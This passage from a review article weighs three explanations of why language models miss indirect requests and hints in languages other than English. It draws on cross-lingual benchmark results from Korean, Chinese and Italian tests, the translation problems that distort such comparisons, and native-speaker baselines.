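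Some evidence points the other way. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) looked for English moral norms in models' answers in other languages and found that their influence varied by model. Holding a culture's values is also different from interpreting requests by its conventions. A model could have thoroughly American opinions about family life and still know that a Hebrew speaker who asks whether it is possible to close the window wants it closed.

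### Too little text, too small a model

The best argument for the coverage account is that request conventions are part of a language and occur often in it. If a model is trained on enough Hebrew dialogue, its data will include many *efshar* questions after which somebody closes a window or passes the salt. The model can learn what these questions are for the same way it learns what words mean. It would then miss requests mainly in languages with little training data, or when it is too small to retain what it was trained on.

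da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tested general comprehension by changing only the language of a passage. Five models read translations of the same 150 articles and answered the same questions in English. The score measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder questions it averaged 0.456 for English passages and 0.078 less for the 16 main comparison languages, a loss of about 17%. All five models lost quality, and languages with fewer digital resources tended to lose more (rank correlation −0.59).

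But Portuguese already lost 0.061 despite having plenty of text, so scarcity cannot explain most of the gap. The scoring may explain some of it, because a model can copy wording from an English passage but has to translate a Portuguese one and may pick a synonym that earns no credit. But human judges also preferred the answers from better-resourced languages in 61.6% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

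Work on newer and larger models fits the account better. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) finds that models infer speakers' intentions more accurately when they are larger and trained on better raw text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with high-resource languages, 89.9 with medium-resource ones and 75.4 with low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 with low-resource languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested indirect meaning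 itself and found that small Llama models did far worse in Chinese than in English, while the best model did about equally well in both.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the account but also raises a problem for it. *INCLUDE-2.0* pairs exam questions in 91 languages with English translations. Four commercial models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 3 to 9 points higher in the original languages than in English. Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored higher in English. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 47% in English and 35% in the original languages. Larger open-weight models scored higher overall than smaller ones, but the gap between their scores in English and in the original languages was not reliably smaller.

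Every model also did worse on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region, by 14.5 points on average for the commercial models. Defenders of the coverage account can reply that the local facts are rare in the training data. But they could say the same about any custom a model gets wrong, including how people ask for things, and then no result could count against the account. The coverage account differs from the convention account only if it predicts that a model generally good at Korean will also recognise Korean requests.

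### Tests that are not equally hard

Suppose a model identifies 82% of the requests in an English test and 70% in a Korean one. The Korean requests may be harder, even for Koreans. Native speakers don't respond to every indirect request either, as Clark's study of liquor merchants showed. Without native speakers' scores on each test, the 12-point gap could come from the model or from the test items.

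Translating the same items does not solve the problem. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, examined translated tests with a method from educational testing. In its simplest version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with *b* = 0. Dhar and colleagues estimated *b* separately in each language and used the most stable items to put the scales in line, so that a language that was harder overall would not count against every item. On average, 48% of the school mathematics problems and 32% of the general-knowledge questions still differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. The average shift in the mathematics test was 1.14, enough to lower that 73% chance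 to 47% if the item became harder.

Hints depend on idiom and custom much more than arithmetic does, so their difficulty probably shifts more between languages. Dhar and colleagues conclude that comparability should be "demonstrated, not assumed". They tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and stronger models may cope better with awkward wording. Some of the shifts will cancel out in a long test. A fault that makes every item harder would be more serious, because their method would attribute it to a harder language and could not distinguish it from a weakness in the model.

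*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traced most of a large gap between languages to errors in scoring and translation. GPT-5 scored 97.6% on a mathematics test in English but 80.0% on the same test in French. The scoring program did not treat "2.000" as two thousand, though French writers may use a full stop this way. Fixing this recovered about 10 points. The translations also had errors, such as a German question that asked how many girls were in the scouts when the English asked how many were *not*. Correcting both problems reduced the gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250.

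Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, also found that translation errors lower scores, even after allowing for whether the model could answer the English original. Tests of implied meaning have similar faults. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2026) had to consult other language versions to understand English items translated from Korean.

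Such errors can distort scores in English as well as in other languages. On questions that do not depend on region, such as those about physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in Romanou and colleagues' English translations. Physics is no harder in English, so the machine translation probably lowered the English score. Translation errors may also explain part of the commercial models' apparent advantage in other languages.

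The corrected mathematics test does not rule out the coverage account, though. The smaller Gemma 3 12B still scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili. Hints are also harder to check than sums, because only native speakers can say whether a Korean hint is as obvious as an English one. Small tests add further uncertainty. With 94 items, the number of Japanese company answers in *Ebisu* (2026), a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

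### What each account predicts

| Observation | Convention account | Coverage account | Measurement account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models against small ones | A gap remains in the best models, even in languages they otherwise handle well. | The gap is large in small models and close to zero in the best, except where text is scarce. | The gap changes when someone repairs the items or the scoring. |
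| Conventional forms against hints | Errors cluster on routine forms with no English counterpart and on hints that rest on local custom. | Both suffer in a weak language, and routine forms improve sooner because they are common in text. | A wider gap on hints tells us little unless native speakers find the hints equally hard in both languages. |
| Models trained mainly on the language | More text helps little if post-training still follows English-speaking norms. | These models do better in that language. | Item difficulty alone makes every model's score move the same way, whatever its training. |
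| Direction of errors | Models make the errors an English speaker would make, mostly literal but sometimes over-reading. | Errors are of many kinds and include mistakes about plain facts. | The direction means little without a native baseline and some remarks that are not requests. |

Several likely results would fit more than one account. All three are consistent with small models doing worse than large ones, and with hints being harder than "Can you ...?" in every language. If the best models show no gap between languages, the coverage account may be right, or the test may be so easy that they score near 100% in both. An excess of literal errors fits the convention account, but a model that is weak in Korean may also make such errors because it relies on the words it recognises.

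Results from models trained mainly on Korean are hard to interpret for a similar reason. These models learn Korean vocabulary and conventions from the same text, and a Korean company may also use Korean raters in post-training. Their scores can still provide evidence against the measurement account. Suppose one such model scores 80% in Korean and 70% in English, while a model trained mainly on English scores 65% in Korean and 75% in English. If the Korean items were merely harder, both models should do worse on them, but the model trained mainly on Korean does better.

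### Where the accounts part

A good test would begin with items that native speakers of each language get right equally often. If the best models still missed more of the Korean requests than the English ones, differences in item difficulty would no longer be a good explanation. Researchers could then ask the models plain questions about the same dialogues, such as who is speaking and which window is open. A model that answers these as well in Korean as in English but still misses more of the Korean requests has trouble with the conventions for making requests in Korean.

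A larger share of the errors would also have to be literal readings than among native speakers, since people miss hints too. The opposite error, taking a literal question as a request, would be stronger evidence. If Wierzbicka was right that Polish lets fewer questions serve as requests, a model that applies English conventions should mistake some literal Polish questions for requests. General weakness in Polish gives no reason to expect that particular mistake.

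It is hard to infer the cause of the errors from what removes them. *CARE* (2025) reports that more training on text in a language raised models' scores on cultural questions by 1 to 3 points out of 10, and that further training on people's preferences among culturally relevant answers added 0.2 to 0.4 points. *CARE* stresses that the preference training helps even models that already know the language well, which fits the convention account, but the text produced the larger gain. Even if post-training removed the errors, that wouldn't show that conventions were the problem, because post-training can also improve comprehension of the language. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), a post-training dataset that was only 13.1% non-English improved reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. A cleaner experiment would explain Korean request conventions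 to a model in English without giving it more Korean text. If its errors disappeared, the model had lacked knowledge of the conventions rather than of the language.

It also matters whether people hint to an assistant at all. If Korean and Persian speakers type plain instructions, even a real gap in how well models understand hints would affect few of them. *Vibe to Code* (2026) observed five Japanese designers who prompted AI tools in Japanese, a language rich in vague hedges such as *na kanji de* ("with that sort of feel"). The study included no speakers of other languages and does not claim that Japanese caused the vagueness. Designers may ask for a certain "feel" just as often in English.

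## Results when the same model is tested in more than one language

Two tests from 2026 compare how well the same models understand indirect speech in English and in one Asian language. In both, the best models did about equally well in the two languages, while several weaker models did much worse in the Asian language. Neither test has native speakers' scores for its indirect requests, so harder items could explain a gap between the languages.

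### Korean and English hints with pictures

Kim and colleagues' test, READI ("Read the Room, Read the Image"), has 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English. Each item has a picture, a remark by someone in the picture and four possible interpretations. In one Korean item the remark is *Jeogi bin geot gateunde?*, "I think that spot over there is empty", and the speaker is suggesting that a driver park there. The wrong answers are that the speaker is only describing the parking space, is scolding the driver for missing it, or wants someone to run over and hold it. Choosing the plain description is a literal error. All 102 remarks are indirect requests or suggestions, so the test cannot measure over-reading.

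The items come from the upper two levels of the directness scale, with hints divided into strong and mild. "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint because it mentions what the speaker wants, and "The air feels stuffy" is a mild one. Kim and colleagues adapted the English items from published studies of English requests, and seven native speakers checked them. Native speakers wrote new dialogues for the Korean items, and linguists reviewed them. The two sets therefore share a design but contain different situations.

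Kim and colleagues tested three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and the Korean model HyperCLOVA) and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the open models, A.X-4.0-VL-Light and KoLLaVA, specialise in Korean. Guessing would score 25%. The last column of the table is recalculated from the published scores for each level.

| Model | English | Korean | Korean, with the three levels weighted equally |
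|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| HyperCLOVA | 78% | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 76% | 52% | 64% |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light | 76% | 52% | 64% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 76% | 49% | 62% |
| LLaVA | 51% | 25% | 25% |
| KoLLaVA | 29% | 33% | 29% |

With so few items, chance alone can produce a gap of several points. The usual 95% margin for the difference between two scores is

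margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the scores and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. For Gemini 3, scores of 0.93 on 45 items and 0.88 on 57 give a margin of 0.11. Its true gap could be anything from 16 points in favour of English to 6 in favour of Korean. Qwen3's gap of 24 points has a margin of 18, so it is probably real, but it could be as small as 6 points or as large as 42. The Korean scores also contain some small error, since no whole number of correct answers out of 57 comes to 78% or 52%.

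A bigger problem is that the Korean set contains far more hints. The English set has 15 items at each of the three levels, so a third of it consists of conventionally indirect requests such as "Can you ...?" Kim and colleagues do not give the Korean numbers, but Qwen3's scores allow an estimate. It got all the conventionally indirect Korean requests right, 48% of the strong hints and 44% of the mild ones, but only 52% overall, so conventionally indirect requests must make up roughly a tenth of the Korean items. With the three levels weighted equally, GPT-5.2 no longer does worse in Korean, and Qwen3's gap falls from 24 points to about 12. These figures are also rough, because about half a dozen Korean items get a third of the weight.

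### Which hints the models missed

Strong hints account for most of the remaining gap. On average, the eight models interpreted 85% of the English strong hints correctly but only 58% of the Korean ones. One possible reason is that the English items came from published research, so the models may have seen similar examples in training.

With mild hints, the commercial models did better in Korean, where they averaged 75%, than in English, where they averaged 64%. The advantage came from HyperCLOVA (76% against 53%) and GPT-5.2 (67% against 53%), while Gemini 3 did slightly worse in Korean (83% against 87%). It may be due to chance, because there are only 15 mild English hints and a single item changes a model's score by almost 7 points. Still, if English-trained models failed in "high-context" Korean, we would expect them to do worst on mild hints, which leave the most unsaid.

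Kim and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that Korean-specific commercial models "consistently outperform" the multilingual ones in Korean as hints become fainter. HyperCLOVA, the only Korean-specific commercial model in the test, scored 81% on strong hints, against an average of 86% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and 76% on mild hints, against 75%. The Korean-specific open models beat the other open models by 2 points on strong hints and 3 on mild ones. Their scores also fell less between routine requests and mild hints, but mainly because they scored only 50% on routine requests, against 78% for the other open models. KoLLaVA scored 20% on routine requests, which is below chance.

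HyperCLOVA's overall scores are better evidence for an effect of Korean training. They barely differ between the languages, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored 4 or 5 points lower in Korean. But differences of that size are well within the margin of error, and A.X-4.0-VL-Light, which also specialises in Korean, got exactly the same overall scores as Qwen3.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the models struggle in Korean because they lack cultural knowledge, not simply because indirect speech is difficult. In English, the models did reliably worse on more indirect items (*r* = −0.45, *p* = .002). In Korean, the relationship was weaker and not significant (*r* = −0.22, *p* = .109). But the Korean items were almost all hints and varied little in indirectness, so one would expect a weak correlation whatever caused the models' errors.

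Kim and colleagues' analysis of individual errors is more persuasive. The models often treated a Korean hint as a description of the scene, even when the picture showed a mess or a troubled face. Some of the errors involved Korean food customs, differences between generations, or words that imitate a sound or manner. Such cultural errors were rare in English, but Kim and colleagues do not count them, so it is unclear how much of the gap these errors explain.

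The pictures mattered less than the researchers intended. When they shuffled the pictures so that each remark appeared with an unrelated one, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English and 81% in Korean. It must have worked out most of the answers from the remark and the four options. In one English item, a student says "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?", and the correct answer, that she wants to borrow the notes, is clear without seeing the classroom. Gemini 3's small disadvantage in Korean disappeared with the wrong pictures, which is another reason not to conclude much from it.

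### The same stories in English and Chinese

PILAPS, which Cao and colleagues published in November 2026, allows a closer comparison because most of its items exist in both languages. It covers eight kinds of implied meaning, including irony, deceit and humour. The task closest to requests is called indirect speech and has 20 short stories in each language.

The Chinese stories were adapted from another language, with names, idioms and customs changed to fit. Three language models each produced a Chinese version of every story. Annotators rated the versions on how natural they sounded, how well they kept the meaning and whether the wrong answers still worked as intended, then corrected the best version by hand. A second annotator rated a sample without knowing which model had produced each version, and the two annotators' ratings were within one point out of five in 97.4% of cases.

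Cao and colleagues gave eight other models each story with three differently worded instructions, so each model gave 60 answers in each language. They also classified each model by the language its developers mainly work in.

| Model | Developers' main language | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | English | 96.67% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 95% | 83.33% |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 75% | 75% |
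| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 88.33% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Chinese | 93.33% | 98.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chinese | 80% | 73.33% |

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, accounts for the entire gap between the English average (87%) and the Chinese average (81%). Without it, the averages are 86% in English and 87% in Chinese.

Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave two more correct answers in Chinese than in English. Llama-3.3-70B gave seven fewer out of 60, a gap of 12 points, but those 60 answers came from only 20 stories, each tested with three versions of the instructions. If the English and Chinese stories are treated as separate samples of 20, the margin of error on that gap is about 19 points. The true margin may be smaller because the stories match across the two languages.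 Only the smallest model's drop of 52 points is clearly larger than chance would explain.

It is also uncertain how many of the 20 stories contain requests. In the example that Cao and colleagues print, Dan accidentally trips Scott while some boys are playing and tells him, "Everybody's being wild." The correct interpretation is that it was not Dan's fault, so the remark is an excuse. A model might recognise excuses well and still miss requests.

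Nobody appears to have published a similar two-language test of the leading models of late 2026. We would not learn much about them from this task, because Gemini 3.5 Flash already gets nearly everything right in both languages.

### Models from English-speaking and Chinese-speaking developers

The clearest result in PILAPS is that, across all tasks, models from English-speaking and Chinese-speaking developers scored about the same in English but 14 points apart in Chinese. Models from English-speaking developers averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while models from Chinese-speaking developers averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese.

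Cao and colleagues tested this pattern with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Switching from English to Chinese raised the odds by about a fifth for the Chinese developers' models and lowered them by about a quarter for the other models. The interaction between a model's origin and the test language, which measures the difference between these two changes, had a coefficient of 0.501 (*p* < .001), so the ratio of Chinese to English odds was about 1.65 times as high for the Chinese developers' models as for the others. The interaction remained significant when the researchers left out any one of the eight models.

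Harder Chinese items alone cannot explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. This is evidence against the simplest measurement account, and at least some of the inequality must come from the models.

However, "origin" is a misleading name for the cause. Three of the four English-origin models are Llamas, which averaged 57% in English and 44% in Chinese. The fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 93.5% in English and 92.9% in Chinese, so an American developer can evidently build a model that does about equally well in both languages, at least on this test. Cao and colleagues describe the interaction without claiming that origin causes it, because they cannot separate a model's origin from everything else its family has in common.

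### Literal errors and prompts that ask about the speaker

More than 84% of the errors on the indirect-speech task were literal, in both Chinese and English. The choice of wrong answers encourages literal errors, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that models take people too literally. In the story about Dan, the literal option is that all the boys were careless, and the other wrong answers are that Dan likes living in the city and that he likes living in the wilderness. A model that misses the excuse is left with only one sensible answer, the literal one. As in READI, no story has the literal meaning as its right answer, so models have little chance to make the opposite mistake of finding an indirect meaning where none was intended.

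A fairer comparison uses longer dialogues from an American and a Chinese television comedy. Ten native speakers of each language, all at the University of Cambridge, answered the same questions as the models. On Chinese irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors, but that 15% is only three answers out of about 20 errors. The models had a higher share of literal errors than the native speakers in both languages on all three tasks, though none of the tasks is about requests.

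Cao and colleagues also tested two prompts that made a model reason before it answered. One asked it to think step by step, and the other asked it what the speaker really thought, felt or wanted. Across all the tasks, the second prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 54.3% to 60.8% in Chinese and from 66.8% to 70.6% in English, which narrowed the gap between the languages from 12.5 points to 9.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly lower in both languages, perhaps because it had little room to improve.

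On the purpose-written stories, asking about the speaker lowered the share of errors that were literal by about 6 percentage points in each language, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by about 1 point. Some answers only changed from a literal mistake to another kind of mistake. The researchers switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models that have it, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so people who use those models with reasoning turned on may get different results.

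### An older test that began in Korean

Models do not always score highest in English, even on tests where their scores differ widely between languages. In *MultiPragEval*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on implied meaning in English, German, Korean and Chinese. They wrote 300 items in Korean, translated them with DeepL and had linguists correct the translations. Native speakers of each language then checked them. Of the 300 items, 240 tested implied meaning and 60 tested literal meaning.

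In one item, Emily asks Charlie why there are so many oranges in his kitchen, and he answers, "My uncle lives in Florida." She should conclude that the uncle sent them. The Korean version has tangerines and an uncle on Jeju Island, the German version has wine and an uncle with a vineyard in Freiburg, and the Chinese version has raisins and an uncle in Xinjiang. A listener can make the same inference in each version if they know what the place is famous for.

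Three of the largest models of the time scored higher in Korean than in English: Claude 3 Opus (87% against 85%), GPT-4 (81% against 75%) and Mistral-Large (66% against 61%). Smaller models usually scored higher in English. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, scored 57% in English and 38% in Korean.

Park and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Korean advantage. The models may have seen an earlier, published version of the Korean questions in training, or the implications may have been clearer in the language they were first written in. Without a native baseline (native speakers' scores on the same items), there is no way to tell. These models are long out of date, but the direction of the gap is still a useful warning, because few readers would have asked whether the translation was responsible if the researchers had started from English and found English ahead.

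### How translation damages an item

Brglez and Vintar found problems in the English translation of the test when they adapted it into Slovene. In one item Emily, who lives in the Middle East, spends her holiday at a forest resort and afterwards says "It was so green." One of the possible interpretations is that she was disappointed to have gone to "a forest beach instead of a beach", but the meaning of "forest beach" is unclear in English. Elsewhere the translators had adapted the remark to English but not the answers, so they no longer matched.

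Idioms are harder to translate because the wrong answers depend on them too. In an item from another English test, a mother says of her son's new girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester", meaning that her behaviour is not natural. One wrong answer is that the girlfriend wears polyester. Slovene has no such metaphor, so in the Slovene version the mother says that the girlfriend "is playing blind mice", a children's game whose name also describes someone who pretends not to see. The wrong answers had to be changed to match, and now include that the girlfriend is blind and that she likes playing hide-and-seek with children. The two items test the same skill but may not be equally hard.

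Translating a hint can cause the same problem. If a Korean hint depends on a custom that English speakers do not have, a translator can keep the custom and make the item obscure, or explain it and make the request obvious. The translator can also replace the custom with an English one, but this produces a new item of unknown difficulty.

Machine translations are less reliable when no one corrects them. In a pilot for *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), native speakers checked 100 English figurative expressions that Google had translated into their language. They judged 13% of the French translations wrong, 21% of the Japanese and 40% of the Hindi. Between 17% and 20% also made no sense in the local culture.

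Translation errors alone could produce a 19-point gap between the French and Hindi scores of a person who understands both languages equally well. If she got 95% of the correctly translated items right and had to guess among four answers on the rest, she would score 86% on the French test and 67% on the Hindi one. Translation programs have improved since 2023, so the effect is probably smaller now.

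Translation can also hide a real gap between languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), when tests moved out of English, models lost almost no accuracy at identifying a text's topic, about 5 points at identifying what a user wanted, and nearly 10 at deciding whether one sentence followed from another. On safety questions, they lost 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. The researchers attribute this difference to the translators, since people had translated the Swahili items on toxic language and a language model had translated the Tamil ones. Models may do better on Tamil written by another model than on Tamil written by people. If so, a test of requests that relies on machine translation could understate the gap between languages that users would experience.

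### What would make two sets of items comparable

The Slovene project shows how much native speakers' scores can change the interpretation of a model's scores. Brglez and Vintar collected 57 complete questionnaires, with at least six answers to every item. Native speakers averaged about 85%, so GPT-5's 81% was close to human performance. GPT-5 scored 67% on obscure or long-winded remarks and 66% on remarks that said too much or too little. Only the second result points to a weakness in the model, because native speakers scored more than 80% on those remarks but also scored only about 67% on the obscure or long-winded ones.

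Brglez and Vintar note that GPT-5 did about as well in Slovene as GPT-4 had done earlier in Korean, and suggest that models may not have improved much between the two. The comparison cannot show this, because nobody knows how Koreans would have scored on the Korean items.

With a native baseline in both languages, researchers can compare how far a model falls short of native speakers in each:

adjusted gap = (natives − model in Chinese) − (natives − model in English)

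The television dialogues in PILAPS provide an example, though they test humour, irony and other implied meanings. Native speakers averaged 82.5% on the Chinese dialogues and 76.7% on the English ones, so the Chinese questions were apparently easier. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90% in Chinese and 86.7% in English, which makes it look better at Chinese. But it beat the native speakers by 7.5 points in Chinese and 10 in English, so the adjusted gap favours English by 2.5 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same adjustment widens the gap in favour of English from 18 points to 24. Ten students per language are too few for a reliable baseline, and a difference of 2.5 points is too small to be meaningful, but the Llama result shows that raw scores can understate the gap between languages as well as exaggerate it.

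Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, used a better design but tested a simpler skill. Linguists adapted 40 short English items into 11 other languages, each working in their native language and consulting one another to keep the versions alike. A typical item says that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers of each language answered every item, as did GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

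Native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages. The three models scored between 75% and 91% in English but only between 51% and 59% in Japanese, where guessing would score 50%. Japanese speakers did at least as well as speakers of the other languages, so harder items cannot explain the models' low scores in Japanese. None of the models did best in English. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94% in Spanish and 82% in English. The same design could be used to test requests, but these scores do not carry over to them because the models are old and the items are entirely literal.

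A test of requests in English and another language should have half its items written first in each language, because translating only from English gives English the advantage that Korean may have had in *MultiPragEval*. Both language sets should have the same proportions of routine requests, strong hints and mild hints, which READI's do not, and enough innocent remarks to show whether models mistake them for requests. *VakyArth* avoids translation by using items that native speakers wrote in four Indian languages. Because these items don't match across languages, comparing the languages depends even more on native speakers' scores.

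The choice of native speakers for the baseline also matters. Kim and colleagues traced some errors to differences between Korean generations, so a hint that is plain to a Korean grandmother may puzzle a student. If the baseline included only students, a model's failure to understand the grandmother would look normal.

To find out whether a model misses a request because of the language or the custom, researchers could borrow a method from the AI data company Scale AI. Its researchers had native speakers write questions in their own languages and then translate some of them into English. Models did much better in English on mathematics problems with a local setting, but on average no better on questions that required cultural reasoning. A test of requests could translate a Korean hint into English but keep its Korean setting. If a model missed the hint in Korean but understood it in English,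 its trouble was with the language. If it missed the hint in both, it probably did not know the custom, provided that bilingual Koreans could recognise the request in English.

All this would take many more items than either test has. At Gemini 3's scores in READI, just reducing the margin of error on the gap between languages from 11 points to 5 would take about 260 items in each language.

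## Results of tests written by native speakers in one language

Researchers can avoid translation problems by writing a test directly in the language they want to study. Brglez and Vintar recommended this after adapting their Slovene items, because native material gives more genuine situations and harder questions. Native speakers have now written tests of indirect speech in Korean, Italian, Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The Korean and Italian tests also include sentences that the speaker means literally, so they can reveal when a model reads an indirect meaning into a literal sentence, as well as when it takes an indirect one literally. The hints of Kim and colleagues and the indirect-speech stories of Cao and colleagues include no such literal sentences.

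### One sentence, two situations

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, wrote 240 Korean items in 120 pairs. Both items in a pair end with the same sentence, which the speaker means directly in one situation and indirectly in the other. One pair uses this remark:

- *Bakke nalssiga jonne.*
- outside / weather / is nice
- "It's nice outside."

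In the first item, Younghee is getting ready to go out and asks her husband Cheolsu about the weather, and he answers with the sentence. In the second, Cheolsu has spent their free weekend lying on the sofa, and Younghee says the sentence to him because she wants them to go out. The test offers four descriptions of what the speaker is doing. One is correct, one would be correct for the other item in the pair, and two are random, so guessing would score 25%. A listener who always took the sentence literally would get every direct item right and every indirect item wrong.

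Koo and colleagues gave the test three times to each of 12 models. The models all date from May 2024 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer ones. Fifty-two Koreans aged 20 to 30, none with a major related to linguistics, took the same test.

| | Direct items | Indirect items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% | 71% |
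| Mistral-large | 84% | 56% | 70% |
| Mistral-medium | 88% | 46% | 67% |
| Solar-10.7B | 84% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 26% | 34% |

The totals for Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-large differ by only 2 points, but Mistral-large made more of its errors on indirect items, getting 44% of them wrong compared with 16% of the direct ones. Opus did slightly worse on direct items, with 31% wrong compared with 25% of the indirect ones. The typical mistake on a direct item would be to read Cheolsu's weather report as a suggestion.

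Seven of the 12 models scored higher than the native speakers on direct items, but none did on indirect items. Mistral-medium tended to choose the literal answer, which is correct in half of the test, so its 88% on direct items does not mean that it understood direct Korean better than Koreans do.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates how well a listener tells two kinds of case apart from how readily the listener says yes. In this test, "yes" means hearing an indirect meaning. If *H* is the share of indirect items that the listener gets right and *F* is the share of direct items that the listener gets wrong, then

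*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means that the listener distinguishes the two situations better. A positive *c* means a leaning towards the literal reading, and a negative *c* means a leaning towards the indirect one. Koo and colleagues' scores give these values:

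| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.75 | 0.31 | 1.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral-large | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 0.42 |

The two models were about equally good at telling the situations apart, and both were worse than people. Only Mistral-large leaned towards the literal reading, while Opus had the same slight leaning towards the indirect reading as the Koreans. These values are approximate because the calculation counts every error as a confusion between the two readings, but some wrong answers were random options.

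*Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts* (Orsini and Brunato, 2025) used similar pairs in INDIR-IT, a set of 100 short Italian scenarios. In one pair, Fausto asks Margherita *Puoi guidare?* ("Can you drive?") as they are about to go out to eat. In the first scenario he is tired, so he is asking her to drive. In the second she has a headache, so he may only want to know whether she is fit to drive. The set has 30 such pairs with routine forms, most of them requests, and 40 scenarios with no routine form.

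Participants rated the plausibility of four interpretations from 1 to 5 instead of choosing one. This suits sentences that can be meant both literally and indirectly. Twenty-one Italians rated 81 of the scenarios, with seven people rating each, and three models rated the same ones. The next table shows how much higher the indirect interpretation scored than the literal one, on average.

| Scenario | Italians | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
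|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine form, situation favours the indirect reading | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| Same form, situation favours the literal reading | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| No routine form | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.55 | −1.00 |

All three models handled the routine forms in the first row reasonably well. When there was no routine form, Llama wrongly preferred the literal reading by a full point, while the Italians preferred the indirect one. GPT-4o preferred the indirect reading more strongly than the Italians did, and so allowed for less ambiguity, though this may not be a mistake.

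Orsini and Brunato conclude that larger models are better at this. Llama is the weakest of the three, but the models come from different companies and differ in more than size. The researchers also did not control the models' randomness settings, so a second run might have produced somewhat different ratings.

### Statements that ask for something

Forty of Koo and colleagues' 120 indirect items are statements meant to get somebody to do something, like Younghee's remark about the weather. These were the hardest for the native speakers and for nearly all the models. Native speakers recognised 72% of them, Opus 63% and Mistral-large 38%. Seven of the models scored 26% or less, which is no better than guessing. Several scored well below 25%, as one would expect if they tended to choose the literal option. The 9-point gap between Opus and the native speakers is fewer than four items and could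 be due to chance.

The other indirect items were statements that served as promises, praise or complaints. For example, a mother who says "Tomorrow's dinner menu is beef steak" to a daughter who has asked for beef is making a promise. People recognised 77% of the promises and 91% of the items that expressed a feeling, and all the models did best on the latter too. Koo and colleagues explain that most of the items expressing a feeling contain idioms, such as *kkulmasiya* ("it's honey-flavoured"), meaning the food is delicious. These items are not requests, but they show that models can learn a Korean formula with no close English counterpart, which the convention account would lead us to expect to be difficult.

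A missed hint in INDIR-IT shows what the models had to work out. Fausto wants to buy a new suit but does not trust his own taste, so he asks Margherita:

- *Sei a lavoro domani mattina?*
- you are / at work / tomorrow / morning
- "Are you at work tomorrow morning?"

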